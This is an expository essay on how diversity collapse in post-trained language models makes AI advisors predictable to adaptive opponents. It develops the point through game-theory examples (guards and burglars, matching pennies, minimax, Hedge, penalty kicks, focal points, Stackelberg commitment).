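# Loss of output diversity in language models and the exploitability of AI advisors by adaptive opponents

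## What does it mean for an AI advisor to be predictable to an opponent?

Many people already use large language models for advice and judgement, as *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) notes, and some organisations let them make decisions outright. Before release, developers train a model to follow instructions and to give the kind of answer people prefer. As a side effect, the model's answers to any one question tend to become more alike, which researchers call diversity collapse. This could put anyone who relies on the model at a disadvantage in a contest where an opponent gains by guessing what they will do, because the opponent can often ask the same model the same question and see what it recommends.

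### Four parties and two doors

A warehouse has two doors and one night guard. A burglar will try one of the doors tonight, and he gets in unless the guard is watching it. The guard types the situation into a chatbot, asks which door to watch, and does what it recommends.

The guard is the principal, the person who receives the advice and bears the result. The chatbot is the advisor. The burglar is the opponent, and he is adaptive if he notes which doors she watched on past nights and adjusts. He cannot read her conversation with the chatbot, but he can open his own account, describe a warehouse with two doors, and ask the same question twenty times. If the answer is "left" every time, he tries the door on the right. The model he asks is the surrogate model. It may be the same model that advises the guard, an earlier version of it, or another company's product that happens to give similar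 answers.

Being predictable is a disadvantage in many ordinary decisions. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, mentions shops that hold sales at random so that rivals and shoppers cannot anticipate prices, and tax offices that audit at random to deter evasion.

### Where chance enters an answer

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure uses these probabilities to choose one token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) represents the probabilities as a line of length one, divided into a piece for each token whose length equals that token's probability. The software throws a dart at a random point on the line and adds the token it hits to the text. The model then computes new probabilities based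 on everything written so far, and the process repeats.

Before the throw, the software usually changes the lengths of the pieces. Temperature, written $T$, replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of $T=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability from less likely words to more likely ones, while higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. Suppose the guard's chatbot answers in a single word and gives "left" 70 percent and "right" 30. At a temperature of 0.5 the split becomes 84 to 16, and at a temperature of 2 it becomes 60 to 40. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature falls to zero, always picks the most likely word.

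Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, commonly 0.9 to 0.95, deletes the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Its purpose is to remove the thousands of very unlikely tokens that would otherwise occasionally derail a text. But if "left" has a probability of 0.93 and the threshold is 0.9, truncation also deletes "right", and the model always advises "left". Aboulalaâ describes top-p as the default in deployed chat systems, usually with temperature applied first.

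The random draw that selects the advisor's answer carries no information about doors or burglars. Any preference the advisor has is in the probabilities it assigns to the doors, which a burglar can estimate by asking a surrogate model many times. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Chance affects every token of that reasoning, but by the time the model names a door, the reasoning may have left only one plausible choice.

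### Where the probabilities come from

Training determines how likely a language model is to produce each possible response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training is everything that comes after. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the question-and-answer format by predicting tokens in prompts paired with good responses. In preference tuning, a judge compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses, and then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.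 Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program replaces the judge by checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running the code, and training makes the responses that pass more likely.

Lambert shows the difference between base and post-trained models with one unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large base model completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A post-trained model wrote two sentences about Bush and his dates in office. Developers now repeat and combine the stages of post-training in many ways. Two lines of Olmo 3, an open model family, go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. In *Where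 does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the final model in each line gave answers much more similar in meaning to one another than the base model's were.

### The same problem as a game

The warehouse example has the same structure as matching pennies, a standard example in game theory. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. If the sides match, the first player, like the guard, wins a penny from the second. If they differ, the second player, like the burglar, wins a penny from the first. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

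A player with a pure strategy takes the same action every time the situation is the same, such as always watching the left door. A player with a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, such as watching the left door on 70 percent of nights. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given opposing strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone. Matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, because if either player favored one side, the other could exploit it.

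Exploitability measures how costly a lean is. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it, for zero-sum games between two players, as the opponent's payoff from a best response minus the opponent's payoff in equilibrium. Let the guard watch the left door with probability $p$. A burglar who tries the right door wins a penny with probability $p$ and loses one with probability $1-p$, so he expects $2p-1$. If he tries the left door he expects $1-2p$. He takes whichever is larger, and his equilibrium payoff is zero, so the exploitability of the guard's strategy is $|2p-1|$. Applied to the chatbot that gives "left" 70 percent, this yields:

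| Sampling setting | Chance of "left" | Exploitability, in pennies a night |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 60% | 0.21 |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 0.69 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 1.00 |

Raising the temperature helps in this case only because the right odds are even. If one door protects more than the other, the equilibrium odds may be uneven, and a high temperature would push the advice past them toward even odds.

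Some papers measure exploitability by the principal's loss instead of the opponent's gain. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) subtracts the worst payoff a strategy can receive from the value of the game, which is what a player gets in equilibrium. The two measures agree in two-player zero-sum games. In other games they can differ, because an opponent may gain without the principal losing the same amount, so it matters whether a reported figure measures the gain or the loss.

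### Varied wording, varied action, and being hard to predict

People who call a model's output diverse may mean that its wording varies, that its recommendations vary, or that a particular opponent cannot guess its next recommendation. A model can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Sampling almost guarantees that an advisor's wording will vary. If the most likely token has a 45 percent probability at every step, the most likely ten-token answer appears only about once in 2,900 tries, and the guard could ask every night for months without reading the same sentence twice. But the probability that the advisor recommends the left door is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that recommend it, and that sum can be 100 percent no matter how many ways the advisor can word the recommendation.

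Measurements on real models show that varied wording can hide similar content. Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 models write stories from prompts. Between the base model and the finished version trained to reason, a score for variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for differences in meaning between the stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that models' comments on student essays resembled one another 27 to 50 percent more than human teachers' comments did. The gap grew to 48 to 59 percent once the researchers masked superficial variation.

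Even a diversity score based on meaning only loosely reflects differences in the recommended action. "Watch the left door" and "watch the right door" count as nearly the same sentence under most such measures, but they have opposite consequences for the burglar. Two quite different essays on warehouse security may also both recommend watching the left door. Measuring how varied an advisor's recommendations are therefore requires counting the recommendations themselves.

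Counting how often a model picks each action can also give a misleading picture of how predictable it is. Foster had models play a version of matching pennies under many forms of the prompt, with each action listed first in half of them. In the symmetric version of the game, Gemma 4, an open-weight model, reasoned before choosing as the matching player and chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Each action came up exactly half the time overall, the rate expected from a fair coin, but anyone who knew the order of the list could have predicted every choice.

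An opponent can also predict a model's next choice from its past ones. In another task, Foster told six models to choose between two letters with equal probability and showed them their own earlier choices. Five of them chose each letter close to half the time, but they switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, while independent fair draws would switch in about 50 percent. A guard who alternated like that between two posts would spend about half her nights at each, but a burglar who saw where she stood last night could usually predict where she would stand tonight. Choosing the right probabilities (strategy selection) is a separate skill from making unpredictable choices that follow them (implementation).

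It is also possible to be unpredictable with no randomness at all. Say the guard tells the chatbot that the camera on the right door failed this afternoon, and the chatbot, as it always would, sends her to the right door. A burglar who has not heard about the camera may guess wrong. One who broke the camera himself will not. Predictability is therefore a relation between an advisor and a particular opponent. If $I$ stands for everything the burglar knows, his best guess about the guard's door is right with probability

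$$\max\big(P(\text{left}\mid I),\ P(\text{right}\mid I)\big),$$

and on average extra knowledge can only raise that number.

### What the opponent may know

A burglar who knows which model advises the guard can practise against another copy of it. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested models in a game that rewarded them for giving different answers. Two copies of the same model still matched 27 percent of the time on average, compared with 8 percent for random pairs of models. The right model to practise against is easier to pick when fewer models are in wide use. This is one reason to worry about monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models.

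The prompt is harder for an opponent to get, and small details in it can change the answer. When Qwen3.8, another of Foster's models, had to answer without reasoning, it chose an action 29 percentage points less often when the prompt labelled it J rather than F. A burglar who knows roughly what the guard asked may still wrongly predict which option the model favours. He may also not know about the broken camera, the delivery due at six, or a standing instruction that her employer has placed before every conversation.

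The guard's past moves show her opponent habits such as alternation. They also let him test a surrogate model against what she did and keep it only if it predicts well. This works even if he never learns which model she uses.

A burglar who knows the model, the prompt, the private facts and the past can work out at most the odds for tonight, but one who knows the present random draw knows which door was chosen. Computer scientists who study programs that must respond to requests as they arrive have long classified opponents by how much they know about such draws. The weakest kind knows the program but none of its random results, an adaptive kind sees each result only after committing to its own move, and the strongest knows everything, including the random number generator. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, in *On the power of randomization in on-line algorithms*, worked out how little randomness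 can achieve against adaptive opponents in that setting. Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020), in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries*, restate the result that randomization does not help at all against the strongest kind.

Randomizing protects a player better in matching pennies, as long as the draw stays secret. Its secrecy depends on how the system produces and stores its random numbers. When Foster gave models an external source of random numbers, the software derived each number from a stored seed so that auditors could replay every draw. Someone who stole such a seed, and knew how the advisor turned numbers into doors, could work out the doors in advance. For the guard's purposes, an adaptive opponent doesn't have the seed. He may know her model, her prompt, her private facts and every door she has watched, but if she picks tonight's door with a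 fair and independent draw, he will still guess wrong half the time.

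## Why does an opponent who can predict you make it worth randomizing?

Flipping a fair coin protects the guard when her two doors are worth the same to the burglar. Suppose instead that each night she must cover one of two sites, site A with goods worth 3 and site B with goods worth 1. The burglar picks one site and takes the goods if she isn't there. If she is, he gets nothing, so his gain is always her loss.

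### The right odds for two unequal sites

Let $p$ be the probability that the guard covers A. A burglar who tries A expects to gain $3(1-p)$, and one who tries B expects $p$. If he knows $p$ he picks the better target, so her expected loss is

$$\max\{3(1-p),\ p\}.$$

If she always covers A, he goes to B and she loses 1. If she sometimes covers B instead, B becomes a worse target for him and A becomes a better one. At $p=3/4$ the two targets are equally good, and she loses 0.75 on average whichever he picks. If she covers B more often than that, he goes to A, and her average loss rises three times as fast as it fell.

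| Guard's strategy | Burglar's best target | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | B | 1.00 |
| A nine nights in ten | B | 0.90 |
| A three nights in four | either | 0.75 |
| A two nights in three | A | 1.00 |
| Fair coin | A | 1.50 |
| Always B | A | 3.00 |

The fair coin is worse than no randomness, because the guard loses more with any mix that covers A on fewer than two nights in three than she would by standing at A every night. This matters for an advisor whose randomness comes from its temperature setting. Suppose a chatbot happens to recommend A with the right probability, 75 percent, at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it recommends A 90 percent of the time, and the guard loses 0.90. At a temperature of 2 it recommends A 63 percent of the time and she loses 1.10, so she would do better with a chatbot that always recommended A.

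The guard cannot get her loss below 0.75 against a competent burglar, because he can guarantee himself that much. If he tries A one night in four, she loses $3/4 \times 1$ when she covers A and $1/4 \times 3$ when she covers B, which is 0.75 either way. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees meet in this way in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write $x$ for the guard's mixed strategy, $y$ for the burglar's, and $U(x,y)$ for his expected gain. The minimax theorem is then

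$$\min_x \max_y U(x,y) \;=\; \max_y \min_x U(x,y) \;=\; v,$$

where $v$ is the value of the game. On the left the guard commits to her odds first and the burglar responds to them. On the right he commits first. With pure strategies the order would matter a great deal: a guard who had to commit first would lose at least 1, while a burglar who had to commit first would get nothing. Mixing closes that gap. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* gives a more general form, for a defender and an attacker, that covers any continuous payoff which is convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's.

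In this notation, the exploitability of the guard's strategy is

$$e(x) = \max_y U(x,y) - v.$$

Exploitability is 0 for the three-in-four mix, 0.25 for always covering A and 0.75 for the fair coin. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) uses the word differently, to mean how much a player could gain by changing their own strategy while the opponent's stays fixed. That number depends on the opponent's current strategy. If the burglar tried A every night, a guard who covered it three nights in four could save 0.75 by covering it every night, although the formula above gives her an exploitability of 0.

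### Publishing the odds

The loss of 0.75 is calculated for a burglar who knows $p$, so the guard would be no worse off if she made $p$ public. She has to hide only tonight's draw, and only until he has committed to a site.

If the burglar does learn the draw, he always goes where the guard is not. A guard who covers A three nights in four then loses 1 on those nights and 3 on the others, an average of 1.5. That is twice what she would lose if he didn't know the draw, and more than the 1 she would lose by always covering A. If she covers A with probability $p$, her expected loss is $3-2p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$.

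How much a leak helps the burglar depends on what he learns. He gains nothing by estimating $p$ from a surrogate model if $p$ is right, but if he gets into her account and reads tonight's answer, he knows the draw.

However, a guard who uses the equilibrium mix loses an average of 0.75 a night even against a foolish burglar who always tries A, whom she could stop completely by staying there. The mix protects her against an opponent who can predict her, but she gives up what she might have gained by predicting him. The equilibrium odds are also the only ones she can reveal safely. If she announces that she covers A half the time, a burglar who did not already know this learns that he should go to A. This reasoning assumes a zero-sum game. When players share some interests, being predictable can be harmless or even useful.

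### Learning over many nights

The guard may not know what the sites are worth to a burglar, or what he is likely to do. She can still learn from what happens. Researchers in online learning, the study of decisions made one after another without assumptions about what comes next, measure such a learner by its regret. This is its total loss over $T$ rounds minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight:

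$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)\;-\;\min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a),$$

where $a_t$ is the action taken in round $t$ and $\ell_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have cost. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss gets as low as that of the best fixed action, or lower.

In the example of the two equal doors, each break-in counts as a loss of 1. If the guard follows a deterministic rule, which picks tonight's door from the record of past nights without using chance, a burglar who knows the rule and the record can work out which door she will watch and try the other one. He gets in on all $T$ nights. But one of the two doors would have been the right one to watch on at least half the nights, so a guard who always watched that door would have suffered at most $T/2$ break-ins. The guard's regret is therefore at least $T/2$. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019)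 proves the result in this form, and *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls it Cover's impossibility result. With more options, the regret can be larger. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that with $K$ actions, an opponent can make any deterministic learner lose every round while the best fixed action loses at most $T/K$ rounds.

The argument applies to any deterministic rule, however sophisticated. A chatbot that reads the log of past break-ins and answers by greedy decoding follows such a rule, as long as its software gives repeatable results. Letting it reason for longer does not help against a burglar who can run the same model with the same prompt and log and get the same answer.

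Randomizing does help, and the best-known method is Hedge, due to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. The guard starts by giving each door a weight of 1. Each night she picks a door to watch at random, with probability proportional to its weight. In the morning she learns which door the burglar tried and multiplies each door's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss she would have had from watching that door and $\eta$ is a learning rate fixed in advance. For two doors and 365 nights, a suitable $\eta$ is about 0.12. If the burglar tries the left door on the first night, the weight of the right door falls to 0.88, and her chance of watching the left door rises from 50 to 53 percent.

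With $N$ actions, losses between 0 and 1, and $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, the expected regret of Hedge satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}},$$

a bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Freund and Schapire. Over the year this comes to about 11 break-ins more than the best fixed door would have allowed, while a deterministic guard can be made to suffer 182 more. Over ten years the bound is 36, or less than one extra break-in per hundred nights.

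Hedge also brings the guard's loss close to the minimax value when the sites are unequal, even if she never works out the equilibrium. Suppose the burglar tries A on a fraction $q$ of the nights. She would have lost an average of $1-q$ a night by always covering A and $3q$ by always covering B, and the smaller of these is never more than 0.75. The regret bound scales with the range of the losses (*From Many Models, One*, 2025), so with losses of up to 3 her regret over the year is at most 34, or 0.09 a night. Her expected loss is therefore at most 0.84 a night against any burglar who cannot see the draw, which is less than the 1 a night she could lose by always covering A.

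This guarantee holds against an adaptive opponent. Hedge computes its weights from past losses alone, so the burglar learns nothing about the guard's next draw from her earlier ones. The bound holds even though he can work out tonight's odds as easily as she can. *PDE approach to the problem of online prediction with expert advice* (2017) analyses this opponent, who knows the algorithm and the current probabilities but not the action drawn from them, and its bound on average regret still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

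The proof bounds the guard's average loss over her possible choices tonight, with the burglar's move held fixed while she draws. If he moves after seeing the draw, his move changes with it, and that average no longer describes her actual loss. He again tries whichever door she left unguarded, every night, and her regret is again at least $T/2$. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) therefore limits the opponent to the adaptive kind.

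*Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) points out that a learner that can play the weighted average of its options, instead of picking one at random, has no random choice for an opponent to learn, and its guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees everything. If protection grew in proportion to the number of guards, a security firm with four guards might post three at A and one at B every night. A single guard cannot be split between the two sites, so she has to choose one at random.

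### The indifference puzzle

The equilibrium of the two-site game is odd because it requires both players to keep to exact odds but gives neither a positive reason to do so. If the burglar tries A one night in four, the guard loses 0.75 whether she covers A, covers B or mixes the two in any proportion. She could cover A every night and be no worse off. The burglar is in the same position.

If the burglar can learn her habits, she has a reason to randomize. Once she stops mixing and he notices, he goes to B every night and she loses 1 each time. Covering A three nights in four is the only strategy that limits her worst-case average loss to 0.75. The puzzle is harder when two strangers meet only once, because the burglar cannot respond to a habit he cannot know about. Game theorists have therefore looked for ways to interpret mixed strategies without assuming that anyone actually randomizes.

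John Harsanyi proposed one in 1973, which economists call purification. Suppose the guard finds standing at A uncomfortable, and the discomfort lowers her payoff there by an amount that varies from night to night and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.1. Only she knows tonight's amount. The burglar likewise gets a small private bonus, between 0 and 0.1, from robbing A. Neither of them randomizes now. In equilibrium, she covers A whenever her discomfort is below about 0.077 and covers B otherwise, and on almost every night she strictly prefers her choice. But the burglar can't observe her discomfort, so to him she covers A with a probability of about 77 percent. As the range of the private amounts shrinks toward zero, this figure approaches 75 percent, her probability of covering A in the original game.

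In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger instead interpret the guard's mix as a description of what the burglar believes. The guard may have a definite plan for tonight, and the 75 percent expresses the burglar's uncertainty about it. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that if each of two players knows the game, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's beliefs, then their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium, even if neither player acts at random.

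A mixed strategy can also describe a population. If 750 of a thousand guards always cover A and the other 250 always cover B, a burglar who meets one of them at random faces the equilibrium odds, even though each guard plays a pure strategy.

Ariel Rubinstein questioned several of these ideas in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991). He thought people seldom decide by lottery outside a casino and like to be able to give a reason for what they do. He was also dissatisfied with purification, because if the guard's choice depends on her knee, a model that leaves out the knee is missing what determines her behavior.

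These readings explain how people might appear to mix without trying to, but they all rely on the opponent's ignorance. A burglar who can consult a good surrogate model may be nearly certain of the guard's plan, rather than 75 percent sure. If all thousand guards follow one chatbot, they may all stand at A. Purification works only to the extent that private facts, such as the guard's bad knee or the broken camera, stay private.

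### How closely people mix

People are not very good at randomizing in the laboratory. Barry O'Neill ran the best-known experiment in 1987. Each player in a pair picks an ace, a two, a three or a joker. One player wins if both show jokers or if they show different number cards, and the other wins otherwise. In equilibrium, both play the joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent. Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round got a nickel.

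On average, players chose jokers about as often as predicted, 36 percent of the time in one role and 43 percent in the other, based on the individual figures reprinted in Walker and Wooders's *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*. Individuals were much further off, with rates from 16 to 72 percent. The order of their choices also made them more predictable. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed O'Neill's data and found strong serial correlation. Several players' choices depended on their opponents' earlier choices, and there was no sign that anyone got closer to minimax play with experience.

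People also base their odds on their own payoffs when they should use their opponent's. In equilibrium, a player's odds have to make the opponent indifferent between actions, so a change in the player's own prizes shouldn't change those odds. Foster describes a matching pennies game, devised by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which one of the row player's prizes is much larger than the rest. The row player should still choose each action half the time, but in Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96 percent of the people in that role chose the action with the large prize.

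Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake. Walker and Wooders studied first serves in ten tennis matches between top players at Wimbledon and other major tournaments. A server aims at the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. Walker and Wooders treated each match as four separate games, according to who was serving and from which side of the court, for a total of 40 games and 3,026 serves. They could not see the receivers' guesses, so they could not calculate how often a server should aim each way. But if both players are in equilibrium, a server should win equally often aiming left or right, since otherwise the server would aim more often in the better direction.

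Servers won 64 percent of points when they served left and 65 percent when they served right. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only one of the 40 games, fewer than the two or so expected by chance. The same test on O'Neill's players gave 10 significant differences out of 50. The tennis result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the test can miss real deviations from the theory. Walker and Wooders calculated its power in a numerical example where receivers should guess left two times in three. If receivers instead guessed left only half the time, the test would have a 58 percent chance of detecting it. A much larger study, *Nash at Wimbledon*, used about half a million serves and a more powerful test. It did not reject equal win rates for men, but women's serves fit the theory less closely.

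The servers did less well at randomizing the order of their serves. They changed direction more often than independent draws would, as people usually do when they try to act at random. When Jimmy Connors served to John McEnroe from one side of the court in the 1982 Wimbledon final, he changed direction 48 times in 78 serves. Independent draws in the same proportions would have produced about 38 changes. Knowing this would have helped McEnroe only a little, since he would have guessed right 62 percent of the time by always expecting a change and 59 percent by always expecting Connors's favorite direction.

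Penalty kicks in soccer are a cleaner test, because the ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds and the goalkeeper has to pick a side without waiting to see where it goes. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that players passed on both counts, with equal success on either side and no dependence on earlier choices. He collected 1,417 kicks from professional games between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. The percentages of kicks that scored were:

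| | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| Kick to natural side | 92.9 | 69.9 |

Palacios-Huerta calculated from these rates that kickers should choose their weaker side 38.5 percent of the time and goalkeepers should go to that side 42.0 percent of the time. The observed figures were 40.0 percent for kickers and 42.3 percent for goalkeepers.

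Given the same scoring rates, a kicker who randomizes at the equilibrium odds scores about 80 percent of the time. Against a goalkeeper who knew the kicker's strategy, always shooting to the natural side would score 70 percent of the time, and choosing sides with a fair coin would score 76 percent. In this game, unlike the guard's, randomizing at the wrong odds is still better than not randomizing.

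Averages over hundreds of players could hide individual tendencies, as O'Neill's did. Palacios-Huerta therefore tested each of the 42 kickers and goalkeepers who had faced at least 30 penalties. Three of them had significantly different success rates on the two sides, and about two would be expected by chance. But with only 30 to 50 kicks per player, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose had even fewer kicks per player in their 2002 study of 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues. They tested predictions that hold for averages over very different players, such as that kickers should aim down the middle more often than goalkeepers stay there, and their data agreed with the theory.

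One plausible reason soccer players avoid the excessive switching seen in tennis is that most of them take part in no more than 15 or 20 penalties a season, against changing opponents, so the last choice is not fresh in anyone's mind. But *Testing mixed strategies in the field* (Sentana, 2025) had junior players face the same opponents repeatedly, and the results were still consistent with equilibrium play.

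It is also unclear whether the skill carries over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had professional soccer players play a laboratory game with the structure of a penalty kick, and reported that they came very close to minimax play there too. John Wooders re-examined the data in 2010 and disagreed. He found that players who had used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too little in the second. This kept their totals near the equilibrium odds, but it meant their choices were not independent.

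The largest data sets come from American sports, and they are the least favorable to the theory. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 professional football plays. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both switched too often between their options. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimated that correcting these mistakes could win a baseball team up to two more games a season and a football team more than half a game.

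## When does being predictable cost nothing, or help?

The guard should randomize because the burglar gains by guessing right, and his gain is her loss. Most questions people ask a chatbot involve no such opponent. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) contrasts zero-sum games, in which players want to keep their strategies hidden, with mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a mixed-motive game, a player often does better by acting in a way that "the other party will take for granted".

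### One action is best whatever the opponent does

An action is dominant if no alternative ever does better, whatever the opponent does. Auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid have a dominant action. Suppose a collector would pay up to \$100 for a lamp. Her gain depends on her bid and on the best rival bid:

| Her bid | Rival bids \$50 | Rival bids \$80 | Rival bids \$120 |
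|---|---|---|---|
| \$60 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| \$100 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| \$130 | 50 | 20 | −20 |

Bidding \$100 is at least as good as the other bids in every column. A chatbot that tells every collector to bid exactly what the lamp is worth to her is completely predictable, but no rival bid can make different advice better. If a collector varied her bids at random, she would sometimes lose a lamp she wanted or pay more than it was worth to her.

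### Nobody gains from guessing

Suppose one drug cures 90 percent of patients with a certain infection and another cures 70 percent. If a chatbot always recommends the better drug, 90 in 100 patients would be cured, compared with 85 if it recommends the weaker drug a quarter of the time. Being unpredictable has no benefit here, because bacteria don't anticipate the prescription and adjust to it. Doctors who don't yet know which drug is better may have a reason to try both, but they can do that openly.

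Predictability is also harmless for most coding questions, since guessing where a chatbot will tell a programmer to look does not change where the bug is. It can do harm if another party can profit from the answer. For example, if a chatbot always recommends the same little-known software package, an attacker has a reason to tamper with that package.

### Both sides gain by matching

Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, telling them that they and a partner would both win a prize if they named the same side. They could not communicate. The payoffs, with the player's own listed first, are:

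| | Partner names heads | Partner names tails |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Name tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two people who each flip a coin match half the time. In Schelling's informal sample, 36 people named heads and 6 named tails, so two of them picked at random would match about 75 percent of the time. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City without prior arrangement. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points. They work because each person expects the other to expect them. They may also depend on local knowledge. Schelling thought Grand Central might have been popular because his respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut.

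When two players are trying to choose the same option, randomizing makes them less likely to succeed as the number of options grows. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that with $n$ options, a player who picks uniformly at random matches a partner with probability $1/n$, whatever the partner does. Two copies of a deterministic model given the same prompt always match. In the paper's experiments, copies of the same language model that were trying to match did so 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for people.

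Identical advice can be harmful when both sides gain by choosing differently, even if neither is trying to exploit the other. In the paper's example, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, half of them highly productive. Each firm's AI agent can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. When the agents study different documents, 73 percent of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 69 percent when they study the same one and so misjudge the same applicants. Predictability could solve this problem, because if one firm announced that it would read CVs, the other could read cover letters, and both would benefit.

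### One side gains by committing openly

A restaurant decides each week whether to clean its kitchen properly, and a health inspector decides whether to visit. A visit costs the inspector 1, and a clean kitchen is worth 2 to her. The restaurant saves money by leaving the kitchen dirty, unless the inspector catches it. If she finds a clean kitchen, the restaurant earns a good rating that is worth more than the cleaning cost. The payoffs, with the inspector's first, are those of an example in Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, to which the kitchen story gives a concrete setting:

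| | Kitchen dirty | Kitchen clean |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the visit | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Visit | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Skipping the visit is the inspector's dominant action, because it gives her a payoff 1 higher than visiting does, whether the kitchen is dirty or clean. The restaurant can work this out, so it leaves the kitchen dirty and she gets a payoff of 1. A chatbot that looked only for the dominant action would recommend skipping, which leads to this outcome.

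Now suppose the inspector can bind herself to visit every week, and the restaurant knows it. The restaurant cleans, and she gets 2. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees the commitment and gives the best response. The inspector gains by giving up her freedom to choose the dominant action, which is to skip the visit. Conitzer points out that announcing a visit without binding herself does not work, because the restaurant knows she would still rather skip it.

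### Announcing odds can beat announcing an action

The inspector can do better still by committing to visit with a probability $q$ and letting the restaurant know $q$, but not whether she will come this week. The restaurant expects $q$ if it cleans and $1-q$ if it doesn't, so it cleans whenever $q$ is above one half. She then expects

$$2q+3(1-q)=3-q.$$

| Inspector's commitment | Restaurant's response | Inspector's payoff |
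|---|---|---|
| Never visit | Dirty | 1.00 |
| Visit with probability 49% | Dirty | 0.51 |
| Visit with probability 51% | Clean | 2.49 |
| Always visit | Clean | 2.00 |

She can get as close as she likes to 2.5 points a week, which is more than she would get by committing to any single action. The threat of a visit keeps the kitchen clean, and she saves the cost of a visit almost half the time. But the odds have to be right. If an advisor aimed for visits 51 percent of the time and produced 49, she would lose almost 2 points a week once the restaurant learned the true rate.

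The guard in the two-site game could publish her odds without losing anything, but the inspector must publish hers, because knowing them gives the restaurant a reason to clean. Both have to hide the outcome of each random draw. If the restaurant knew each week whether the inspector was coming, it would clean only in the weeks she visited. Committing to visit with 51 percent probability would then be worth 1.51 to her, and she would do better to visit every week.

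Schelling had found the same effect in a different game, where the leader earned 2 by committing to either action and up to 2.6 by committing to a mix. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showed more generally that a leader who can commit to a mix does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game played simultaneously, apart from complications when the follower is indifferent between responses. Committing to a single action offers no such guarantee, and the guard does worse if she commits to one site. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players.

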